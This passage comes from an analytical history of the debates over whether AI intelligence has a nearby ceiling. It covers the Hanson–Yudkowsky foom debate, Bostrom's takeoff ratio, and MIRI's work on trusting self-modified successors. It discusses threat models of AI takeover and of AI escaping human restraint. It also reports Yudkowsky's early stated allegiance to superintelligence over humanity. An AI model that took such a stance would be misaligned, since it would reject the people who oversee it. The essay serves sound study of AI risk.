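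OpenAI's actual bound gives no saving at this size. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the formula comes to about 2^1050, which is worse than trying every choice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider found that the method itself tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

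Those programs can handle some practical problems with millions of variables. They could already do this when most researchers believed the hypothesis, and they became no faster when it turned out to be false. Theorems about the worst case as inputs grow are therefore a poor guide to what a more intelligent machine could do in practice, whether they support a limit or count against one.

The refutation is more informative about the evidence for hardness. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, had included a document listing reasons to believe that various problems are hard. For two of them, the main reason besides personal opinion was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. Mahoney had noticed in 2008 that this kind of evidence compares a problem with the people who have attempted it. It gives little reason to expect a ceiling for a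 mind better at finding methods than they are.

The case for P ≠ NP is somewhat better, because a fast method for one of the hardest problems in NP would give fast methods for all the others. Fortnow did not expect AI to settle the question soon, and thought settling it would need new techniques that AI would not find on its own.

He did think that AI was already providing many of the benefits people had hoped to get from P = NP. If P equaled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs. Less than five years later, AI was finding proofs by itself, although it had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave it for the October release.

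Fortnow asked his readers what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other means. Even strong encryption protects less than the mathematics suggests. Branwen noted that, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency has many ways around it, including stealing keys, exploiting software bugs and intercepting computers in the post.

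## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and its aftermath, 2008 to 2013

In 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how quickly improvements get harder, which neither could measure. They returned to the subject in dozens of long posts on Overcoming Bias between June and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the exchange. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise from insignificance to overwhelming power.

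Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. Their main disagreement was over how likely a single AI written by programmers was to go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

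Yudkowsky noticed that most critics objected to the claim that the rise would be fast, while Hanson objected to the claim that it would be local. The main change from 1998 was that they now argued about whether one project could keep the gains to itself, as well as whether improvement would speed up or peter out. Neither defended a nearby ceiling. Hanson thought the world economy might soon double every week to a month, which requires much room above the present level.

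### Engelbart's tools and the history of growth

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which tells investors that it will secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would make anyone believe it. As a real example, he described the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

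Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting" and called Engelbart's project insufficiently recursive. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong essay online by October 2012, explains this with Amdahl's law. If a programmer spends 5% of the day looking through code, a tool that makes this instant speeds up the whole job by only about 5%. But the essay also applies this arithmetic to AI. If an AI's thinking is spread evenly over twenty components, perfecting one gains only about 5%, and a large gain requires improving nearly all of them.

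Hanson also pointed to earlier sharp increases in the growth rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump was roughly due, though he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. He also thought latecomers had shared more of the gains each time. Chimpanzees could not copy humans, but latecomers to farming and industry could copy the pioneers and still did well.

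Hanson expected AI companies to be more like factories than chimpanzees. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge that one system can take from another. He argued that if AIs improve mostly by gathering content, and companies buy, sell and leak it, no project will get far ahead of the others.

Four events are a small sample, and Yudkowsky objected that grouping them with self-improving AI nearly settles the question in advance. He preferred the origin of life and the arrival of human minds as precedents, but Hanson saw no reason to accept those. The history is therefore some evidence of how a transition might go, but it doesn't establish which precedents apply to a machine that redesigns itself.

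### Evolution, brains and culture

Yudkowsky described the history of the world as a history of design. Before life, stars formed and burned out, and no star passed on the traits that had made it last. Natural selection was the first process to build on its own successes. Human brains came much later, and they could pass on skills through language and produce complicated artefacts in an afternoon.

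In 1998 Yudkowsky had said that chips improve while their designers' brains stay the same, and he now applied this idea to all of history. He argued that genes produced cats and butterflies but rarely changed how natural selection works, with sexual reproduction as one exception.

A self-improving AI would be different. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it uses the old method itself, it can install the new one and will then be better at the next problem of that kind.

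He also argued that evolution had met no diminishing returns in its search for better brains, at least up to the human level. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. If each step in intelligence needed ten times as much searching as the last, the later steps should have taken much longer.

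Hanson replied that the factor of four was far from enough to show this, and in December he wrote that he still did not understand the argument. Yudkowsky then made the argument more precise. He agreed that mind design runs into diminishing returns somewhere, but thought this would happen well above the human level, because nothing is special about that level and human thinking has many visible flaws. He guessed that correcting them would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he might see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

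Hanson was right about this. The flaws are good evidence that better minds are possible, so they count against a ceiling exactly at the human level, but they are weak evidence of how much work it would take to fix them. The evolutionary evidence also covers intelligence only up to the human level, and the disputed improvements are all above it.

### The chain reaction in numbers

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate the idea of a threshold. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplier, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split.

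In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite a few inches at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000 times, while each fission caused an average of only 1.0006 further fissions (k = 1.0006).

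Suppose a pile starts with 100 neutrons and each generation is k times as large as the one before:

| Multiplier | Neutrons after 100 generations | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 throughout | 37 | 0.7 | 0.004 |
| 1.01 throughout | 270 | 14,500 | 2.1 million |
| Falling steadily from 1.01 to 0.99 | 245 | 1,200 | 99 |

In the comparison with AI, a neutron stands for an improvement, and k is the number of further improvements that each one makes possible, like the ratio in Yudkowsky's 1998 model. At k = 0.99, 100 initial improvements still lead to a total of 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 before the AI reaches its ceiling. At 1.01, the AI keeps improving until something outside the model stops it.

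The third row shows why the assumption of a constant multiplier is disputed. The AI starts above the threshold and at first seems likely to run away, but as it uses up the easy improvements, k drops below one and the process dies down. Hanson had been arguing since 1998 that people make the easiest improvements first, which amounts to saying that k falls.

Uranium atoms are all alike, so they are about as easy to split in the thousandth generation of neutrons as in the first. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that an AI, by contrast, has to invent a new improvement each time. He suggested ignoring the differences between improvements and estimating the average multiplier, k. But the model takes k as an input and cannot predict it, and an average from the first hundred improvements is a poor guide to the next thousand if k is changing. The multiplier might even rise, since each improvement could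 make the AI better at finding others.

It also doesn't indicate speed, an omission that *Why AI may not foom* criticizes. Fermi's reaction was slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that are released late. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that with the same k but no wait for those neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. An AI above the threshold could likewise take a week or a century to double its ability, depending on how long each round of improvement takes.

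### Must self-improvement die out or run away?

Yudkowsky argued that if brains that stay the same produce accelerating technology, brains that improve along with the technology should produce something much more extreme. He expected this feedback either to stop almost at once or to "go FOOM". Growth at a pace people could follow would, he thought, need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared this to flying through a keyhole.

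He gave examples of self-improvement that stopped. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself, but it becomes perhaps 50% faster and then never improves again. EURISKO got a little further before it stalled.

The keyhole is wider than he suggested, though. If an AI's intelligence, I, grows at a rate of I^a, then, as in Billy Brown's formula, an exponent above one makes intelligence infinite in a finite time, and an exponent of exactly one gives exponential growth. With any lower exponent, intelligence still grows without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. For example, with a = 0.5, an AI that starts at 1 and initially gains one unit a year reaches 36 after ten years and about 2,600 after a hundred. Its intelligence keeps growing without running away, and a wide range of values for a gives a similar result.

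Even Yudkowsky's own example of feedback produces ordinary exponential growth rather than a runaway increase. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year earns $100 over ten years if the owner spends the interest, and about $159 if the owner reinvests it at the same rate. *Why AI may not foom* makes the same point about bank accounts and rabbits, which grow exponentially but slowly enough for people to understand and control.

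Hanson replied that many things in an economy speed one another up, yet total growth is still usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model with two factors that reinforce each other can easily predict growth to infinity if it leaves out everything that slows them down.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that intelligent redesign of minds might bring diminishing returns even where blind evolution had brought accelerating ones, and called this a "small conceivable loophole." The possibility was close to Hanson's main objection, and Yudkowsky gave no measurement that would rule it out.

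### Twenty insights

By December Hanson thought the dispute came down to how many powerful insights into architecture remained and how quickly anyone could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. He considered this nowhere near enough, because he estimated that an AI would need more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to stronger than the whole world. To fit sixty doublings into a week, it would have to double every 2.8 hours.

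Yudkowsky did not accept these figures. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. He also said that a foom lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument.

On those numbers, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for the stage before nanotechnology, because a factor of a million is six orders of magnitude. But the two men may have been measuring different things. Hanson meant something like total economic output, and Yudkowsky did not say what his orders of magnitude measured.

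Hanson also asked for evidence that such insights lay close together. In AI research he had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect undiscovered insights, including that people good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that chimpanzees cannot do science at all. Hanson answered that people with low IQs cannot do top-level science either, and that nobody has reason to think their brains have a different architecture. He thought humans had overtaken chimpanzees mainly by accumulating culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it and a great deal afterwards.

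The audience voted before and after the debate on whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32, and support for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33. Hanson won narrowly, but there was a larger change in the number of people who took a side, which fell by 20.

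Neither debater changed his main position. Hanson restated his view in 2011 and again in 2013, granting only that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be something new. Yudkowsky conceded side issues. He withdrew his claim that economists do not study where discoveries come from after readers pointed him to a literature on the subject, but he found its account of how ideas arise unconvincing. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, LessWrong's later reposting of one of the essays, noted that each man had tried to explain the other's arguments by naming a bias, and that this had not helped "even a little".

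### Kruel's searchlight

Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the Singularity Institute, raised the question of returns more directly in 2011. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* he wrote, "We simply don't know if intelligence is instrumental or quickly hits diminishing returns." He compared intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. A brighter light reaches further, but progress still slows down if each doubling of intelligence only doubles the reach and the next important discovery is three times as far away as the last.

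He added that a rational machine might decide not to improve itself. If becoming more intelligent takes a lot of time and computing power, the machine may do better by pursuing its goals with the intelligence it has, or by buying better sensors. He also suspected that luck plays a large part in great discoveries, which would give a more intelligent searcher less of an advantage over evolution than people suppose.

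Readers answered some of Kruel's examples well. He had argued that an eagle can lift more than three quarters of its own weight, while a large cargo aircraft does only somewhat better. One reader replied that physics makes small things stronger for their size, whoever designs them. Kruel had also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, which AlphaZero later did.

Nobody answered Kruel's central premise in this way. One reader replied that returns seem to accelerate up to the level of a smart human, but Kruel was asking about minds above that level. Others raised computational complexity, which if anything supported his premise. Nobody estimated how quickly further improvements would get harder to make.

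Kruel's conclusion goes further than his premise, though. He doubted that the evidence justified putting the probability of an intelligence explosion above 1%, but if nobody knows how returns behave, he can't rule out the favourable case with 99% confidence.

### Muehlhauser's one-line replies

In November 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute from late that year, collected objections in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* and gave each a short reply. Many came from a magazine feature in which well-known technologists commented on the Singularity. The brevity is understandable because he marked the page as under construction, but the replies show which objections people at the institute thought they could dismiss quickly.

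| Objection | Muehlhauser's reply | Did it meet the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can only get so big and so fast (Jeff Hawkins) | Physics allows enough intelligence to transform the solar system | Yes, for physical limits. It leaves open how hard those limits are to approach |
| Intelligence needs training and experience, which take time (Hawkins) | It may not need outside experience, and a machine spread across the internet could learn in billions of places at once | Partly. Many learners can share work but cannot shorten a single long experiment |
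| The world already has billions of general intelligences (David Deutsch) | Machines can be faster, copy themselves and coordinate their goals | Yes. These are relevant differences |
| People can keep up by using the AI's own advances | People cannot install a new algorithm in their brains, and the AI might not share it | Yes for people, but not for rival AI projects |
| No small set of insights will greatly improve AI (Hanson) | An AI could improve itself in thousands of ways relatively quickly | No. Hanson doubted that it could do this quickly |
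| If an intelligence explosion were possible, it would have happened by now | "Not true" | No. The reply gives no reason |

Muehlhauser's answer to Hanson relied on the speed of digital machines and the ease of copying them. Hanson had already addressed this point in July 2011, noting that every competing AI team would have the same advantages, which might speed up the whole field without putting one project ahead.

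The catalogue never had a separate heading or reply for diminishing returns, the claim that each improvement might take more effort than the last. In the comments, someone who was evidently Kruel linked to the searchlight essay and boldly claimed that his criticisms were better than the technologists'. Someone replied that this was not such a bold claim, judging by what the page contained so far.

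### A doubling time of 58 years

*Why AI may not foom* develops the same doubt further than Kruel did. It ranks possible improvements by gain per unit of effort, then divides them into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. Because an AI that is twice as good works twice as fast, its doubling time stays the same only if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before.

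Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each tier takes three times as much work as the last, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third takes 27. If each tier takes only one and a half times as much, the second doubling takes nine months and the third about seven, and the AI gets through every tier within four years. Yudkowsky's threshold is still there, but the difficulty can change from tier to tier, and someone could try to measure it.

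As evidence, the essay cites a study of compilers. Between about 1970 and 2001, better compilers made one common type of program run 3.3 times as fast and another 8.1 times. Speed doubled about every 18 years for the first type and every 10 years for the second, far slower than chips improved over the same period. Compilers must handle many kinds of programs, and the essay suggests that a general AI would be similarly hard to improve broadly. But people wrote the compilers, so the study cannot show what happens when a program improves itself.

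The essay also gives an example in which someone in 2080 builds an AI equal to the world's entire community of AI researchers, who have by then put 80 years of work into its software. Each year the AI adds the equivalent of one year of research, an increase of 1/80, or 1.25%. At that rate its software doubles in about 55 years, or 58 by the essay's rougher arithmetic.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats software quality as proportional to the years of research behind it. If quality had instead been doubling every five years when the AI took over, the AI would at first also double it in five years. The model also makes speed proportional to hardware, so an AI that obtained a hundred times as many computers would need about seven months instead of 55 years. The essay acknowledges this and recommends keeping such an AI away from extra hardware. It claims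 only a decent chance of smooth growth, and its example shows well that feedback alone need not make growth fast.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's most careful treatment of the subject, examines how much a mind gains by using its thinking to become better at thinking. Yudkowsky called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. The mind might buy more computing power, build faster computers or find better algorithms. If these produce enough new thought to make further improvements possible, the process continues.

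He described three possible worlds, using k again:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Returns rise only with the logarithm of the work put in, so a million units of work might bring a return of 13.8 units. Adding those 13.8 to the original million and starting again raises the return by about 0.00001. A machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might exist, but a million of them would achieve little more than one, and hardly anyone would pay to build them.
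- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. AIs gradually take over the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up without a sudden break. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was a fair description.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one and each round is short. The AI rewrites its software or obtains more computers, without having to wait for new chip factories.

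In a footnote to the report, Yudkowsky said he did not mean the comparison with uranium as an argument by analogy. He also pointed out that AI is harder to predict than a pile of uranium, which does not try to push the control rod back out. By presenting the fizzle and the combustion as positions that evidence might support, he treated diminishing returns more fairly than he had in 2008, when he had been tempted to say that history ruled out a gradual takeoff.

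Yudkowsky still thought an intelligence explosion more likely, relying largely on a new reading of the fossil record. His LessWrong announcement, *New report*, includes this argument as a sample of the contents. Natural selection enlarges a brain only while the extra tissue is worth more to the animal than the energy it uses. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for a long time. He inferred from this that extra brain tissue had become more valuable as brains grew, presumably because evolution was also improving their wiring, so that larger brains also used each neuron better.

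He cautioned that this does not show how intelligence rises with brain size, since most of the difference between modern humans and the much earlier *Australopithecus* was probably in how their brains were wired. He also allowed that selection for intelligence might have become stronger over time, which would make later progress look easier than it was. There is also a selection effect, because only planets where intelligent life evolved have anyone to study the fossils. A smooth path to intelligence on Earth may therefore be weak evidence of how hard the path usually is.

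The reading is plausible, but it is about how much brains helped animals compete with one another. An ape only slightly better at solving problems might have many more descendants by outwitting its rivals. If Hanson was right about culture, a brain also became more valuable as there was more to learn from others. Yudkowsky had also said in 1998 that brains stopped growing when extra neurons were no longer worth the energy they used. By the same reasoning, the returns eventually became too small to favor larger brains.

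The report also considers how well people think in groups. Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that large groups use their members' intelligence very inefficiently, so a single better mind might achieve more than many ordinary ones. In the discussion of *New report*, he guessed that teams of up to about five work fairly well and that returns fall off steeply at a hundred or more. One reader objected that thousands of physicists at CERN do things no small team could, and that scientific progress may simply be getting harder. Another said that computers are better than people at dividing up a chess search. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether groups are limited by bad coordination or by hard problems, and only bad coordination would give a single mind an advantage.

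Yudkowsky conceded that the central quantity was unknown. Fermi understood atoms well enough to calculate which layer of uranium would make his pile critical, but nobody understood thinking that well. Nobody knew how hard it would be to improve a general AI by adding hardware or changing its algorithms, when an intelligence explosion would start, or how capable an AI would have to be to start one. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which historical facts would prove it wrong. This was close to what Hanson had asked of Billy Brown in 1998. It also largely granted Kruel's premise, although Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion about how seriously to take the risk.

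### Caplan's two reasons to yawn

In September 2013, the economist Bryan Caplan responded on Econlib to the book of the debate. He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. His first reason for doubt was that intelligent adults do not become more intelligent over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. His second was that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off, so each gain in intelligence should be smaller than the last.

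Several commenters answered Caplan's point about adults by noting that people cannot rewrite their brains, while an AI could change its code. This reply addresses the premise of his argument, and Yudkowsky had said much the same in 1998. Others claimed that people do make themselves more intelligent, by learning how to study or by using computers. The commenter Stephen Diamond noticed that these two replies conflict. Caplan's point is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that people already improve their own intelligence and that machines will just continue the trend.

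Most people who replied to the claim about levelling off accepted it and asked where the level would be. A commenter called Carl wrote that human technology often levels off far beyond anything in biology, giving nuclear weapons and fibre-optic cable as examples. Another, jsalvatier, said that a process which must stop eventually need not stop anywhere that people would consider reasonable. This answers Caplan's argument as he stated it. A quantity that starts at 1 and follows an S-shaped curve towards a limit of 1,000 will still be growing at 90% of its original rate when it reaches 100, so someone watching it up to then would see little sign of the limit.

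Eelco Hoogendoorn was the only commenter to argue for a limit close to the human level. He wrote that the brain already works at the scale of single molecules and that silicon could not come close to its energy efficiency, so he expected anyone trying to surpass it to hit physical limits quickly. Yudkowsky had claimed in the 2008 debate that neurons give off around a million times as much heat per operation as physics requires. If that is right, the brain's efficiency is hard for engineers to match in silicon but well below the physical limit.

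## How the assumption of no nearby ceiling entered alignment research

By 2013 nobody had measured how quickly self-improvement gets harder, but the Singularity Institute had worked for more than a decade as though there were no ceiling near the human level. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and said the institute aimed to reduce the risk that such an explosion would end in catastrophe.

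The absence of a ceiling does not justify that aim by itself. The full argument has about five steps:

1. Machines can become far more capable than people.
2. They may do so before people have time to react.
3. Such a machine would have power over everyone else.
4. Its intelligence would not make its goals good.
5. People must therefore get its goals right in advance, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

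In 1998 Yudkowsky accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth, so he wanted to build the machine as fast as possible.

### Allegiance to the Singularity

In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and that he would side with the new minds if he had to choose between them and people. He assumed that moral questions have true answers. He could not work out the ultimate good himself, but he thought a superintelligence would be better at finding it, more likely to be influenced by it, and better able to bring it about. He also thought that if there was a sound argument that the Singularity was wrong, the superintelligence would discover it and stop.

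On this view, a distant ceiling is reassuring, because a mind far above the human level should also have far better moral judgement.

Yudkowsky thought it dangerous to give an AI fixed goals. An order to serve humans fails if the AI comes to count robots as humans, or extermination as service. He wanted an AI to support every goal by logic, so that if its reasoning went wrong, its goals would collapse and it would do nothing. In a list message that December, he considered an AI whose programmers had built in two values that turned out to conflict, and said he would want to be very far from it, "like the Magellanic Clouds". In another message that month, he wrote, "What matters is that the intelligence exist." Once it did, he said, he would have handed over the responsibility.

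Yudkowsky did not expect this to be safe for people. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Den Otter (1998) quoted a post in which Yudkowsky was still sure that the "Powers" would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. In the symposium he also admitted that if morality was arbitrary after all, he could be "suicidally wrong".

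In the same symposium, Bostrom disagreed about goals. He called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and adopt some worthy purpose. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and his only doubt was why anyone would build one. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

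The two men agreed about how powerful a superintelligence would be. Bostrom already accepted the fourth step, but he treated unintended values as an avoidable accident. He used the link between a machine's values and those of its makers mainly to argue that people could predict the future. Neither man yet described giving a machine safe goals as a hard technical problem that someone had to solve first.

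### From any superintelligence to a Friendly one

Yudkowsky also wanted to hurry because he feared that people would use nanotechnology in war. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, in a post that den Otter (1999) quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to take off was 2020, but he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. His most optimistic date for the AI was 2006, and the war could come as early as 2003. Den Otter concluded that people needed a spacecraft to escape.

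In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to win this race by building a seed AI by 2010, or preferably 2005. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, and a new industry would pay for the rest by selling AI tools to programmers. The AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. After Yudkowsky and others set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private research team would now do the work.

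At about this time Yudkowsky began to study how to give an AI a morality. He described the change in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* in September 2008. Until 2000 he had wanted a superintelligence of any kind, by any method that seemed like it might work. Friendly AI, his name for AI that reliably benefits people and does not harm them, began as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". If there was no moral truth for a superintelligence to discover, it would need another source of good goals.

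Having a fallback let Yudkowsky doubt his original plan gradually. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%. He later thought this was much too slow. In 2001 he still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, and in 2002 he still thought the old plan might have worked. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the whole change to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the final realisation in 2003.

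Documents from the time support the order of events in his account, but one detail fits less well. The 2008 essay describes the assumption he abandoned as the belief that AI, unlike other technologies, can't be dangerous. Yet in 1998 he had written that the Powers might dismantle everyone he loved. He had seen the danger to people but expected that whatever a superintelligence did would be right.

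Yudkowsky's view of limits did not change. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) still expected a single self-improving AI to become superintelligent very rapidly and then potentially have nearly absolute physical power. He kept the first three steps of his argument for hurrying but changed his mind about the fourth, which made it an argument for caution.

### Designing for the worst case

*Creating Friendly AI* also gave a reason to assume a high ceiling that did not depend on believing in one. When engineers plan a toll bridge, the cautious forecast of its income assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use it. The cautious structural design assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky applied the same distinction to AI:

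| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious assumption for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it take to pass the human level? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Does the AI need help to improve? | Yes, from people or real-world operations | No |
| Does it have to cooperate with people? | Yes, within the existing economy | No, because it has its own nanotechnology |
| Can people recover from a serious mistake? | Yes, by switching off the first version | No |

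He also argued from the stakes. An AI that controls traffic might put a few million people at risk, while a superintelligence would endanger billions. A 0.1% chance of losing all 6 billion people has an expected toll of 6 million, about the same as a certain disaster with the traffic AI. He said he did not follow such arithmetic strictly, but thought that stakes should count as well as probabilities.

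This meant that objectors now had to show that a rapid rise was practically impossible, which nobody had claimed to do. More's doubts of 1998, for example, were reasons to think a rapid rise unlikely. Someone designing for the worst case can accept all of them and carry on, because the design still has to work if a rapid rise happens.

Yudkowsky conceded, however, that designers can make their assumptions so cautious that the problem becomes impossible. He also ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it would fail in the long run, and he assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force. If the ceiling is only slightly above the human level, locked-down computers and human inspectors might work indefinitely, and researchers who ignored them would be neglecting the most practical protection available.

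Yudkowsky (2006) repeated the design argument in a chapter he drafted that August for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He quoted Vinge on the speeded-up dog, and the main lesson he drew was to get Friendly AI right. He called absolute power a "conservative engineering assumption" that exposes broken designs.

In 2001 he wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff partly because it was the cautious assumption and had the highest stakes, but also because he thought it the most likely outcome. A reader could reject that forecast and still accept the rule of designing for a rapid takeoff, or the reverse. Later writers did not always say whether they were relying on the forecast or the rule.

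### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, brought the argument to a much wider audience. He distinguished three speeds for the rise from human-level machines to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome depends entirely on preparations already made. A moderate takeoff would give people some time to respond, but not enough to be confident.

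To ask which speed is likely, he used a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, including effort by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. Intelligence rises quickly if the effort is great or the recalcitrance is low.

The ratio is close to a definition, so it cannot show that recalcitrance is low. It can also describe a ceiling, which is a level of intelligence where recalcitrance becomes infinite. Suppose an AI starts at the human level, set to 1, and its optimization power equals its intelligence. With time measured in years and recalcitrance fixed at 1, the AI reaches about 24 in a little over three years. If recalcitrance is instead 1/(1 − I/1.2), where I is the AI's intelligence, it rises without limit as I approaches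 1.2, and the AI reaches only 1.19 in the same period. Bostrom's equation fits both cases, so the outcome depends on what someone assumes about recalcitrance.

The answer also depends on how one measures intelligence. Doubling a computer's power might double the number of square roots it can calculate in an hour but let it forecast the weather only one day further ahead. Recalcitrance has stayed the same by the first measure, but if forecasting one more day requires doubling the power again, it has doubled by the second. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* said the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument was his neglect of what intelligence is.

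Readers who studied the book chapter by chapter also had doubts. In LessWrong's discussion of this chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, one member called Bostrom's case for faster takeoffs weak. Bostrom had suggested that recalcitrance might be low because computers, or written material for an AI to learn from, were already plentiful and could be used once a suitable program existed. The member replied that AI developers had probably used up both already, and that each could produce only one jump. The case for rapid growth therefore had to depend on a huge increase in optimization power.

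A ceiling on useful intelligence slightly above the human level would make AI safety much less urgent. A fast takeoff might still happen, but it would end with machines whose reasoning people could follow and whose mistakes they might survive. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that people might be no more able to negotiate with a superintelligence than chimpanzees are with humans. That comparison would fail under such a ceiling, because people often negotiate with others who are slightly more intelligent.

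The ceiling would not undermine Bostrom's argument about goals, since a machine of ordinary human ability could also have a goal such as making park benches. Machines would also keep several of the advantages he attributed to them, because people could still copy them, edit them and run them faster. A million hostile minds of human ability would be a serious danger, but they would be more like an enemy state than a god, and governments have prepared for enemy states before.

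### Trusting a smarter successor

The assumption of a high ceiling gave MIRI a mathematical research problem. *Creating Friendly AI* had required that an AI's good intentions survive drastic changes to its intelligence and design. If an AI rewrites itself many times, each version has to judge whether the next will keep its goals, without being able to predict everything that more intelligent version will do. MIRI's researchers called this Vingean reflection, after Vinge.

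Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a program takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It must decide whether to build a successor that uses the same rule and axioms. It could approve the successor without checking every future action if it could prove that whatever those axioms prove is true.

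A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents a program from proving that it can trust a successor with the same axioms. If the program can prove the sentence "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A program that could prove this sentence for every P, including false ones such as 0 = 1, could therefore prove 0 = 1. The program can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can trust only one with weaker axioms still. If the first program has enough axioms for ten levels of trust, it can approve a chain of ten successors, and the last one can approve none.

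If the ceiling were slightly above the human level, an AI might reach it in only a few rewrites. Ten levels of trust could then be enough, and people might be able to test each version themselves. But the theorem also applies to successors no more intelligent than their makers. A machine at its ceiling might still replace worn-out parts or move to new hardware for centuries, and it would need a reason to trust each replacement. So the logical problem would remain even with a low ceiling, although it would matter less to people's safety.

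The work also assumed an AI that reasons by formal proof. The obstacle applies to such systems, but it is unclear how far it applies to trained neural networks, which don't choose their actions by proving theorems.

### The first critical try

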